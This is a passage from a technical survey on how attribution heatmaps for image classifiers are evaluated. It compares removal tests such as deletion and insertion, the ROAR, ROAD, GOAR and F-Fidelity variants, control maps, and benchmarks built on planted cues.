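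When they ran the same test with different replacement values, the scores mostly agreed, which seems to contradict Tomsett and colleagues. On ImageNet, deletion scores with a constant colour correlated at 0.87 with those from blurring and at 0.85 with those from random values. The lowest correlation for insertion was 0.54. The team therefore advises choosing one sensible replacement value instead of testing many.

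These correlations are too narrow to support the advice, because Gevaert and colleagues computed them across images for each method separately and then averaged them. If blurring raised every Grad-CAM score by the same amount and left the other methods' scores unchanged, the correlations would still be perfect, but Grad-CAM could move from first place to last. They also stopped deleting pixels after 15 per cent, which keeps the images closer to real photographs than the standard version does.

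### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with different replacement values. The full set of 11 included black, the average or median colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and versions of the photograph with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking changed so much that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the replacement value.

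Insertion rankings were much more stable across the 11 values, an apparent advantage over deletion. However, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while about 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it. The team measured this distance by comparing the network's internal response to each altered image with the most similar response to a training image.

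This difference arises because the two tests get most of their score from different images. With a good heatmap, the class probability in insertion rises while most of the photograph is still missing, whereas in deletion it is high only in the early steps, when most of the photograph is still present. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion favours whichever methods get the network out of its initial unfamiliar state fastest, regardless of the replacement value. The ranking would then be stable because insertion consistently measures that speed rather than the quality of the heatmap. On a patch-based classifier, insertion rankings were somewhat less stable and deletion rankings were as unstable as before.

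### The same problem in a linear model

Picard and colleagues show that the replacement value matters even in a linear model, so the complexity of deep networks alone can't explain these reversals. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get the lowest deletion score when removal sets pixels to black, but the gradient and SmoothGrad get it when removal adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel.

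The two-pixel model f = 2a + 4b can be used to test both claims if b is dimmed to 0.3, which makes the methods disagree. With a = 0.9, the output is 3.0. Gradient times input gives (1.8, 1.2) and ranks a first, while the gradient alone gives (2, 4) and ranks b first. The noise brightens a pixel by 0.5 on average.

| Removal | Output as a, then b is removed | Output as b, then a is removed |
|---|---|---|
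| Set to black | 1.2, 0 | 1.8, 0 |
| Add noise (average) | 4.0, 6.0 | 5.0, 6.0 |

With black, removing a first gives the lower outputs, so gradient times input wins, consistent with the first proposition. With noise, the output rises instead of falling, by 1.0 if a is changed first and by 2.0 if b is. Since a lower deletion score is better, a should again go first, which is the opposite of the gradient's ranking. The proof in the paper's appendix does not account for this sign. The second proposition holds in this example only if the test scores the size of the change regardless of direction.

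The broader conclusion survives the mistake. In a linear model, replacing pixel i with the value v lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i-v)$$

where w_i is the pixel's weight. This is exactly the score that Integrated Gradients gives when v is the reference input. Deletion therefore favours whichever method happens to share its replacement value. With the original brightness of 0.6 for b, black makes b the better pixel to remove first and mid-grey makes it a. Filling the pixels with noise between 0 and 1, as the team did in its experiments, has the same average effect as mid-grey. Neither ranking is wrong, because each answers the question that its replacement value poses.

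The same argument applies to insertion, because in a linear model the contributions of the removed and kept pixels add up to the same total. Insertion should therefore depend on the replacement value as much as deletion does. In deep networks it depended on that value much less, which is further reason to suspect that something else was driving insertion's rankings.

### What a good replacement should do

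Picard and colleagues propose that a replacement value should remove the information in a region without making the image too unfamiliar to the network. They measured information removal by how far the network's outputs fell as the replacement spread across the image. None of the existing values met both requirements. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images.

Some replacements for removed pixels did not work as blanks. When the team gave ResNet-50 images made entirely of a replacement, the network confidently assigned most of them to a class. A grey rectangle looks empty to a person, but the network may have learned to associate it with something.

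Filling the removed region with realistic pixels can restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The filling program replaces removed snow with more snow, and it may also replace a removed dog with snow, which adds to the evidence for "husky". In another example, one heatmap marked scattered random pixels and the other marked a coherent area. The program restored much the same picture in both cases, so the two heatmaps would get similar deletion scores.

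The team's own solution is to compute a blank image for each network. An optimiser searches for an image x* that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2,\qquad x^*=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi^*})$$

Any image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a strength r and a position φ, and the inverse Fourier transform 𝓕⁻¹ converts them back into pixels. The optimiser adjusts only the positions. It keeps the strengths at their dataset average so that the result shares some statistics with real photographs. The function f_ℓ is the network up to the second-to-last layer. If its output is zero, only the fixed biases of the last layer contribute to the class scores.

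The computed images removed information more efficiently than the other replacements while staying closer to the training distribution. They also looked very different from one network to the next, which supports the idea that no single colour is uninformative to every network. But an image that is uninformative as a whole may still carry information when a patch of it replaces part of a photo. The team also acknowledges that the optimiser may miss the best solution. And a better trade-off does not show that the resulting rankings are more accurate.

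### Combining both removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff had suggested a different remedy a few months earlier in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024). They kept the ordinary replacement values and changed the score calculation.

Blücher and colleagues ranked six attribution methods and a random order under 40 settings, which combined five ways of replacing the removed patches, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. For example, when patches copied from training photographs were used as replacements, the most-important-first test ranked Integrated Gradients above LRP, and LRP above the gradient. The least-important-first test ranked LRP first of the three and Integrated Gradients last. When a generative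 model filled in the patches instead, the two tests swapped rankings. The researchers point out that someone could promote almost any method by choosing the settings.

The network's training also mattered. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but only one was trained with heavily altered images. That version still recognised photographs when flat patches covered much of them and the standard version did not, a difference nobody could have predicted by looking at the patches.

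Their remedy starts from a random removal order. Let r be the average class probability as patches disappear at random. A good heatmap should push the curve below r when the most important patches go first, and keep it above r when the least important go first. The room for improvement is at most r in one direction and 1 − r in the other. If a harsh replacement brings r down to 0.2, even a perfect heatmap can gain only 0.2 on the most-important-first test, and differences between methods become hard to see. The other test then has plenty of room. Adding the two gains removes r from the calculation:

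$$\mathrm{SRG}=(r-\mathrm{MIF})+(\mathrm{LIF}-r)=\mathrm{LIF}-\mathrm{MIF}$$

MIF and LIF are the average class probabilities when the most and the least influential patches, respectively, are removed first. Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is essentially the insertion score minus the deletion score, with the same replacement used for both. Ra-NEM later scored well on this measure.

The combined score reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 settings to seven, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across settings was also much lower, at 0.0005 compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate tests.

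Picard and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 attribution methods and ten replacement values and found that the combined ranking still changed with the replacement. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's lack of replacements that remove much information. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the patches that Blücher and colleagues copied from other photographs lowered the network's confidence steeply. The larger number of methods may be part of the reason, since more methods can change places in more ways. The combined score reduces the problem for some sets of methods but does not solve it.

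Even a stable combined score would not show which ranking is right. In the earlier example with two redundant pixels, max(a, b) + 0.1c, the order a, b, c was best for destroying the output and a, c, b was best for reproducing it. On the combined score, a, b, c wins by 0.2 to 0 because the two tests are weighted equally, but a, c, b is still better for someone who wants to know which few pixels are enough for the prediction.

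The two teams also disagree about what a good replacement does. Blücher and colleagues treat a high r as a sign of reliability, because the network can still use what remains of the photograph. By this standard, filling the gaps with a generative model worked best. Its results were also close to those of a patch-based classifier that can skip missing patches, which is good evidence that the filled images did not confuse the network. Picard and colleagues would see the same high probability as a failure to remove information. Each view fits a different stage of the test. When only a few random patches are missing, most of the evidence is still there and the probability should stay high. When almost the whole photograph is gone, a high probability suggests that the replacement has restored the evidence.

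### Control maps

A researcher who cannot find a neutral setting can at least include control maps known to contain no information about the model. If an attribution method does not beat them, its score is not evidence of faithfulness. If a control map wins, as the edge detector did on the least-relevant-first test, the test is probably flawed.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, used control maps in this second way. They compared 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network, and report that their own test was the only one to rank the control maps sensibly on every check. The test alters pixels slightly instead of blacking them out, using the network's gradient to find small changes that push the network towards a wrong answer, so the images stay close to real photographs. SmoothGrad ranked first. But SmoothGrad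 averages gradients, and the alterations also come from a gradient, so it may have had the same kind of advantage that RISE has on insertion.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* shows that isolated altered pixels can lower a network's output whatever information they held, so a compact heatmap might lose to a random control for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends also comparing against the best removal order that a brute-force search can find. This second comparison shows whether a score slightly above random is close to the best possible score or far below it.

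### A worked case: detecting AI-generated photographs

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) applied control maps to refund fraud. Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which people can now forge with image generators. The team built a detector for such forgeries and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence when a customer appeals. A moderator cannot tell by looking whether the heatmap is right, because the signs of forgery are faint statistical traces that may be spread over the whole picture.

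The team compared 18 maps. Three were controls that ignore the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre and the output of an edge detector. For each image, they blurred the highest-ranked patches step by step, calculated the AOPC from the detector's raw score and subtracted the AOPC of the random map on the same image:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{AOPC}_i(\text{map})-\mathrm{AOPC}_i(\text{random})\big]$$

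This paired comparison removes the effect of some images being easier to disrupt than others, which had been a problem in the study by Tomsett and colleagues. A map passes if the 95 per cent interval around its average advantage lies entirely above zero. The team computed the interval by resampling its results 2,000 times and measuring how much the average varied.

These samples should treat photographs of the same scene as a group, because two edits of one scene are not independent evidence. The team's 368 edited photographs showed only 217 different scenes. Sampling whole scenes widened the intervals by 5 to 64 per cent but did not change the order of the methods. The main comparison used 200 of the edited photographs and sampled them individually, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

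The outcome depended on the detector. An early version had learned to recognise file compression instead of forgery, and its repaired successor classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. On those photographs, no heatmap beat the random one. The detector's score hardly responded to anything in the pictures, so a heatmap had little to explain. On fully generated images, two of 13 methods passed, about as many as expected by chance given the number of comparisons.

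The final detector reacted to more of the edits. Of the 17 maps that the team compared with the random map, 12 passed on edited photographs and eight on generated ones. A selection of the results, with intervals in brackets:

| Map | Advantage on 200 edited photographs | Advantage on 60 generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
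| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Edge control | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |
| Centre control | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |

The controls failed the removal test, as they should. On generated photographs, blurring the centre affected the detector less than blurring random patches. But when the methods were scored against the regions that the editing tools were told to change, the edge control won the pointing game with 65 per cent, ahead of occlusion with 60.5. The team attributes this to the dataset's edits, which tend to lie near the middle of the frame.

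Kuturin and colleagues call their standard necessary but not sufficient. A map that passes has beaten noise on one test, with one replacement value and one set of images. The replacement was blur, which their version of occlusion also uses to compute its scores. When the team tried an average colour instead, with the earlier detector, the average advantage of its own region-based methods changed from negative to positive. Those averages were very noisy, and a handful of images accounted for most of the change. The team did not repeat the check on the final detector. Random noise is also easy to beat. A map can pass by marking a few patches that matter and getting the rest wrong, and one of the 12 passed with an advantage of 0.045, barely above the centre control's average of 0.037.

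A map that fails the test may still be useful, because with only 60 generated photographs, a small real advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. The team decided to show moderators a map that combines three of its region-based methods. It describes this map as a way to locate an edit, not as an explanation of the detector's decision.

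## Retraining after removal: what it corrects and what it adds

In a standard removal test, a network's accuracy may fall even if the removed pixels were unimportant, because the altered images differ from those it was trained on (distribution shift). *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which trains a new network on the altered images. Since the new network has been trained on images with blank patches, its accuracy should fall only if the patches cover information needed for classification.

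### The procedure and a toy example

The test works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored t per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method.
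5. Repeat the training five times, and repeat the whole procedure for other values of t.

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative:

$$x=\frac{a\,z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ z>0$$

Here z is the signal, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is separate noise for each feature. The lists a and d are fixed, and a is zero for 12 features. The worst possible ranking puts those 12 first. When the team removed features in that order from a fitted linear model, its accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. When the team retrained the model, accuracy held steady until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the team began removing the informative ones.

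Hooker and colleagues regard the early fall as a false result, but their formula suggests another explanation. The least-squares weights are proportional to

$$a-\frac{a\cdot d}{d\cdot d+0.01}\,d$$

The model normally gives weight to the 12 uninformative features too, because it uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the four informative ones. Removing them therefore disrupts a calculation the model actually performs. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features, because they mix signal and noise in different proportions. ROAR correctly found which features carry information about the label, but these can differ from the features the original model used.

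### Most methods did worse than random

The main experiment tested 18 ways of scoring pixels, using ResNet-50 and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap, a set of bird species. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network classified only 0.5 per cent of the photographs correctly. Networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent, compared with 76.68 per cent when no pixels were removed. Most of the original network's loss of accuracy therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the altered images.

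| Pixels removed first | ImageNet accuracy with 90% removed | Food 101 accuracy with 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean photographs) | 76.68 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients | 69.77 | 82.90 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 |
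| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41 | 15.69 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random, apart from a slight lead for Guided Backpropagation when only 10 per cent of pixels were removed. SmoothGrad did not help. Two related methods did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores from each noisy copy of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Squaring a single heatmap without averaging brought the basic methods only slightly ahead of random, so squaring alone does not explain the large gains. Hooker and colleagues did not establish the cause, but noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

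### A different network

ROAR scores a heatmap of one network by the accuracy of a second network, trained on images with the marked pixels removed. The arthritis network relies on a hospital tag, so a faithful heatmap marks the tag. If the bones in the X-rays also show the disease, a new network trained without the tag learns to use them instead. Its accuracy is barely lower than the original's, so the faithful heatmap gets a poor score.

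Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide importance in this way. They expect a sharp drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone, so they test several levels of removal. But a faithful heatmap need not rank the bones highly if the original network ignores them. For simple models that use only some of their inputs, they recommend recomputing the heatmaps after each retraining. They consider this unnecessary for deep networks, which can use every input, but the X-ray network may still ignore the bones even though it could use them.

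A fall in accuracy is better evidence than no fall, because it shows that the removed pixels held information the rest of the image could not replace. But the original network may not have used that information.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, but note that researchers have applied it only at small scale.

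### The shape of the hole

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, Keep and Retrain, which keeps the highest-scored pixels and removes the rest. They set it aside because it separated the methods poorly, but its results look odd next to ROAR's. In both columns below, the new networks were trained with only a tenth of the pixels in each Birdsnap photograph. Accuracy on clean photographs was 66.65 per cent.

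| Method | Accuracy with only the highest-scored tenth | Accuracy with only the lowest-scored tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad of the gradient | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 55.32 | 12.40 |

The tenth of the photograph that SmoothGrad ranked least important was as useful as the tenth it ranked most important, and both were almost as useful as the whole photograph. Integrated Gradients did worse than random on ROAR but much better than random on the reverse test.

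Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, offer an explanation. The new network can see which pixels are missing, and the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels were removed, and x′ the altered image. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. The information that x′ and M together provide about the class is the same whichever we count first:

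$$I(C;x')+I(C;M\mid x')=I(C;M)+I(C;x'\mid M)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{I(C;x')}_{\text{evaluation outcome}}=\underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}}+\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}}-\underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The outcome largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. A removal test should measure only the feature information, which is the information the remaining pixels add to the mask. The mitigator is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the removed pixels all have one recognisable colour, the image reveals the mask, so the mitigator is zero.

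Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test blanks it out. If both positions are equally common and the background is uninformative, the feature information is 0 bits and the mask information is 1 bit. With a grey fill, the mitigator is 0 and the outcome is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. The retrained network locates the object from the grey patch, so ROAR gives a perfect heatmap the worst possible score. If the fill hid the mask completely, the mitigator would be 1 bit and the outcome would be 0, as it should be.

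The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on complete images. Another network could identify nearly every pixel that had been filled with the average colour.

### ROAD: hiding the mask

Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps in a way that makes the mask hard to see. They set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

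$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}}x+\tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}x$$

Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, a program solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels as exact averages. This is noisy linear imputation. The team measured its effect by comparing how different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10:

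| Rank correlation between | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so the team dropped it. The resulting test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

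The new fill also changed the ranking of four versions of Integrated Gradients. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad moved from last place to first, and VarGrad came last. This reverses the result of Hooker and colleagues, although the images were much smaller and the levels of removal were different.

The agreement between versions of ROAD does not show that its ranking is correct. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 correlate at 0.89, so averaging the neighbours nearly restores an isolated pixel, but a large missing area becomes a smooth patch. ROAD is therefore likely to favour heatmaps that mark compact areas over those that mark scattered pixels, regardless of which are more faithful.

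### Pixels with negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the worse-than-random results and proposed another cause. Suppose cats and dogs can both have pointed ears, but the ears are stronger evidence for "cat". The ears get positive scores in photographs of cats and negative scores in photographs of dogs, so removing the highest-scored pixels deletes them from the cats and leaves them on the dogs. In the altered training set, pointed ears indicate a dog, and the new network learns this rule. Cai and colleagues prove that under certain conditions such features become more informative about the class after removal than before.

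In their extreme example on handwritten digits, 90 per cent of the pixels were removed, and retrained networks reached 78.62 per cent accuracy after random removal and 97.02 per cent after removal by Integrated Gradients. The pixels remaining after removal by Integrated Gradients included those that counted against the correct digit, and in one image of a 9, they formed a 4.

This helps explain why squaring improved the scores in the original study, since squaring moves pixels with strongly negative scores near the top of the ranking. Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR mixed two tests by ranking some maps with signs and others without. They recommend ranking by absolute value, or keeping the highest-scored pixels instead of removing them. To save time and stay closer to the original network, they retrain only its last layer. Doing this with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training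 time is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three small datasets when the team kept only the highest-scored tenth of the input. But on ImageNet it was barely distinguishable from random for Swin-T, a patch-based classifier. The team suggests that contributions may cancel along the straight line from the reference input. This happens for (x₁ − x₂)² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where both inputs get a score of zero.

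Cai and colleagues support their test by noting that it ranks Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above the gradient, as they expected from theory. This is weak support, because such tests are partly meant to settle whether theory predicts faithfulness. The test also fills the gaps with the reference input that Integrated Gradients uses, which favours that method. And when the test keeps the best pixels, any class information in the mask still leaks into the score, but raises it instead of lowering it.

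### The bias towards blurry heatmaps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, started with two controls that contain no information about the network. One removes random pixels and the other removes a random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained networks on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels, % | Accuracy after removing a random rectangle, % |
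|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

The rectangle scores very well on ROAR because a network can reconstruct a bird from a tenth of the photograph's pixels if they are spread across the whole image, but not if they all lie along the border.

The team then blurred real heatmaps before running the test. They used either a Gaussian filter, which averages nearby scores, or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network or the photograph. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and max-pooling in 74. ROAD had the same weakness: Gaussian blurring improved its result in 78 comparisons and max-pooling in 76. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the heatmaps alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent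 of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of removal.

As Song and colleagues point out, processing a heatmap without using the network cannot add information about the network, but blurring can still make the heatmap more accurate. Averaging several noisy measurements adds no information either, yet the average is usually closer to the truth than a single measurement. The improvements from blurring could therefore be partly genuine. The rectangle is stronger evidence because it contains no information about the network.

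Their theoretical example does not depend on blurring. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. One heatmap correctly marks the pixel a given model relies on, and the other always marks the first pixel. Removing the first pixel destroys all the information about the label, so the second heatmap gets the better ROAR score although it reveals nothing about the model.

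The large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may be partly due to this bias, since they tended to remove whole objects. A control that removes random pixels cannot rule that out. Removing random blocks of similar size would be a fairer comparison. The same problem affects *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which presents ROAR as a more rigorous test than ordinary removal. With half the pixels removed, its method reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 30 per cent, lower than any competing method. Without a measure of smoothness, this result does not establish that the heatmaps are more faithful.

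### Dependence on pixel coordinates

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing pixels at all. They treat an image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Blanking a pixel moves the point along one axis, even if the feature that distinguishes the classes is a combination of many pixels. Rotating the axes would change the ROAR result without changing the data or the feature.

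They also argue that ROAR cannot distinguish good scores from bad ones among the relevant pixels. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One attribution method returns (1, 2, 0) and the other returns (2, 1, 0). Either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy drops only when both are removed, and both methods get the same ROAR result.

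GOAR instead subtracts the whole heatmap from the image, at increasing strengths. The result may look unlike any real image, so GOAR adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it, which makes the image more realistic. A new network then trains on these images, and the score is the number of images it misclassifies at one or more strengths. Without the diffusion step, every attribution method again appeared worse than random, because the new network learned to recognise traces of the subtracted heatmaps.

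In a test with two classes and 64 equally important features, Park and colleagues mixed the correct attribution with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR detected the deterioration, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same result throughout. But a test that uses only rankings should show no difference here, because equally important features have no correct ranking. The team accepts that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank them. Most people want a heatmap to rank pixels, so the dependence on coordinates is a smaller problem than the tie between (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0).

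GOAR itself favors gradient methods, because subtracting the gradient moves an image in the direction that lowers the class score fastest. In the GOAR experiments on tabular data, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently ranked highest.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

If the mask leaks because it depends on the heatmap, one solution is to train with masks that do not. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, take a copy of the original network and fine-tune it once on images with up to 10 per cent of their content removed at random. The same copy then serves for every attribution method. To test a heatmap, they take its s highest-scored elements out of N and remove a random selection of

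$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta N)$$

with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The limit keeps the altered images similar to those used in fine-tuning. The score is the fall in accuracy, averaged over 50 random selections. A related procedure in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) prepares language models for missing words.

Randomly removing 10 per cent of the pixels lowered a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 73.23 to 41.81 per cent. A copy fine-tuned on masked images stayed at about 73 per cent, as intended. However, the copy is a different network, and more extensive masking during fine-tuning made its predictions agree less with the original's.

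Zheng and colleagues replaced increasing proportions of a heatmap with noise and checked whether each test ranked the noisier versions lower. On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, when the most relevant pixels were removed, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the reverse order, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where −1 is perfect. F-Fidelity scored −0.60. It scored −1.00 for SmoothGrad-Squared on CIFAR-100 and for both methods on a reduced version of ImageNet. An earlier test that used random partial removal without fine-tuning also scored −1.00 in those three cases. Much of the improvement therefore comes from removing fewer pixels, chosen at random.

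Zheng and colleagues call the noise-based order the ground truth, but it is correct only if the original heatmap was good. If a heatmap marks the bird but the network relies on the sky, adding noise to the heatmap could make it more faithful. The check shows that F-Fidelity can detect damage to a heatmap, which is easier than ranking two different methods.

Partial removal also makes redundancy harder to detect. In the earlier model max(a, b) + 0.1c, with all inputs at 1, suppose a heatmap selects a and b. Removing one of them at random changes nothing, because the other remains. If the heatmap selects a and c instead, removing one at random lowers the output by 0.05 on average. A test based on the model's output would therefore rank a and c above a and b, although removing a and b together lowers the output by 1.

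### Comparison with known answers

Park and colleagues checked ROAR and GOAR more directly on OpenXAI, a benchmark that includes simple models whose important features are known. ROAR's scores correlated negatively with all six measures of agreement with the known answers on all three tabular datasets, from −0.37 to −0.92, so attribution methods that matched the known answers better tended to do worse on ROAR. GOAR's correlations were all positive, from 0.15 to 1.00.

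The comparison did not include F-Fidelity, but it included Eval-X, an earlier test by Jethani and colleagues whose network also trains on randomly masked inputs. On two of the three datasets, Eval-X correlated negatively with the known answers on every measure. Training on random masks therefore does not guarantee agreement with the known answers, at least with Eval-X's heavier masking, which hides each feature half the time.

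GOAR's agreement with OpenXAI is encouraging, but it covers only a few attribution methods on tabular data. One of OpenXAI's simple models is logistic regression, where the natural ground truth is the model's weights. The gradient returns those weights up to scale, but Integrated Gradients does not. A benchmark based on the weights and GOAR both give the gradient a high score, so they could agree even if neither measured what each feature contributed to a particular prediction.

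## Tests with a known answer: planted cues, synthetic data and constructed models

Checking an attribution method against a known answer works only if the answer describes what the model does. Such an answer is easy to get for logistic regression, because the model is a list of weights. For a deep network, researchers have to create one by planting a cue in real data, generating whole images according to a rule, or building a network in which some inputs cannot reach the output.

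### Planting a cue in real data

Suppose every X-ray that shows a tumour also carries a watermark. A network trained on these images may rely on the watermark, or it may recognise the tumour and ignore the watermark. A heatmap that leaves the watermark blank could therefore be right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove this ambiguity by making the original content uninformative. They keep each image's label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add the cue according to the new label. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

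$$\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With r = 0.5, this limit is 50 per cent. A network that classifies 95 per cent of new images correctly must be getting nearly all its useful information from the cue.

The correct region can include places where nothing was added. If one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other along the bottom, a network may look only at the top edge and treat a blank there as evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both edges as correct in every image. Their measure is the share of all attribution that falls inside the region F:

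$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here s_i is the score of pixel i, and a good heatmap should have a share close to 1.

The team trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to tell similar bird species apart. Only one class received the cue, which was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. In the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, none of the five attribution methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the region where the cue could appear. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent there when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. The methods often found a watermark that was present but overlooked the spot where a missing one could have been, so a heatmap may mislead people about why a network made a negative prediction. SHAP also found conspicuous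 watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people need more help with faint ones.

The cue's share of the total score is a stricter measure than it seems. If the cue covers 2 per cent of the pixels and each of them scores 50 times as much as a pixel elsewhere, the cue's share is only about half, even though a viewer would see the cue at once. The small scores elsewhere may even be correct, because a network can respond slightly to irrelevant pixels without changing its decision.

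Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which weights the words before combining them, reached over 97 per cent accuracy. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention, or 10.3 per cent on average over 11 training runs. The attention weights therefore barely singled out the only informative words. One likely reason is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words before assigning the weights, so a noun can carry information about the article in front of it.

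Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. In nearly every setting, their selections were close to the best possible for the number of words the team trained them to select. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, the models also selected some articles from the other half.

### The same object in two networks

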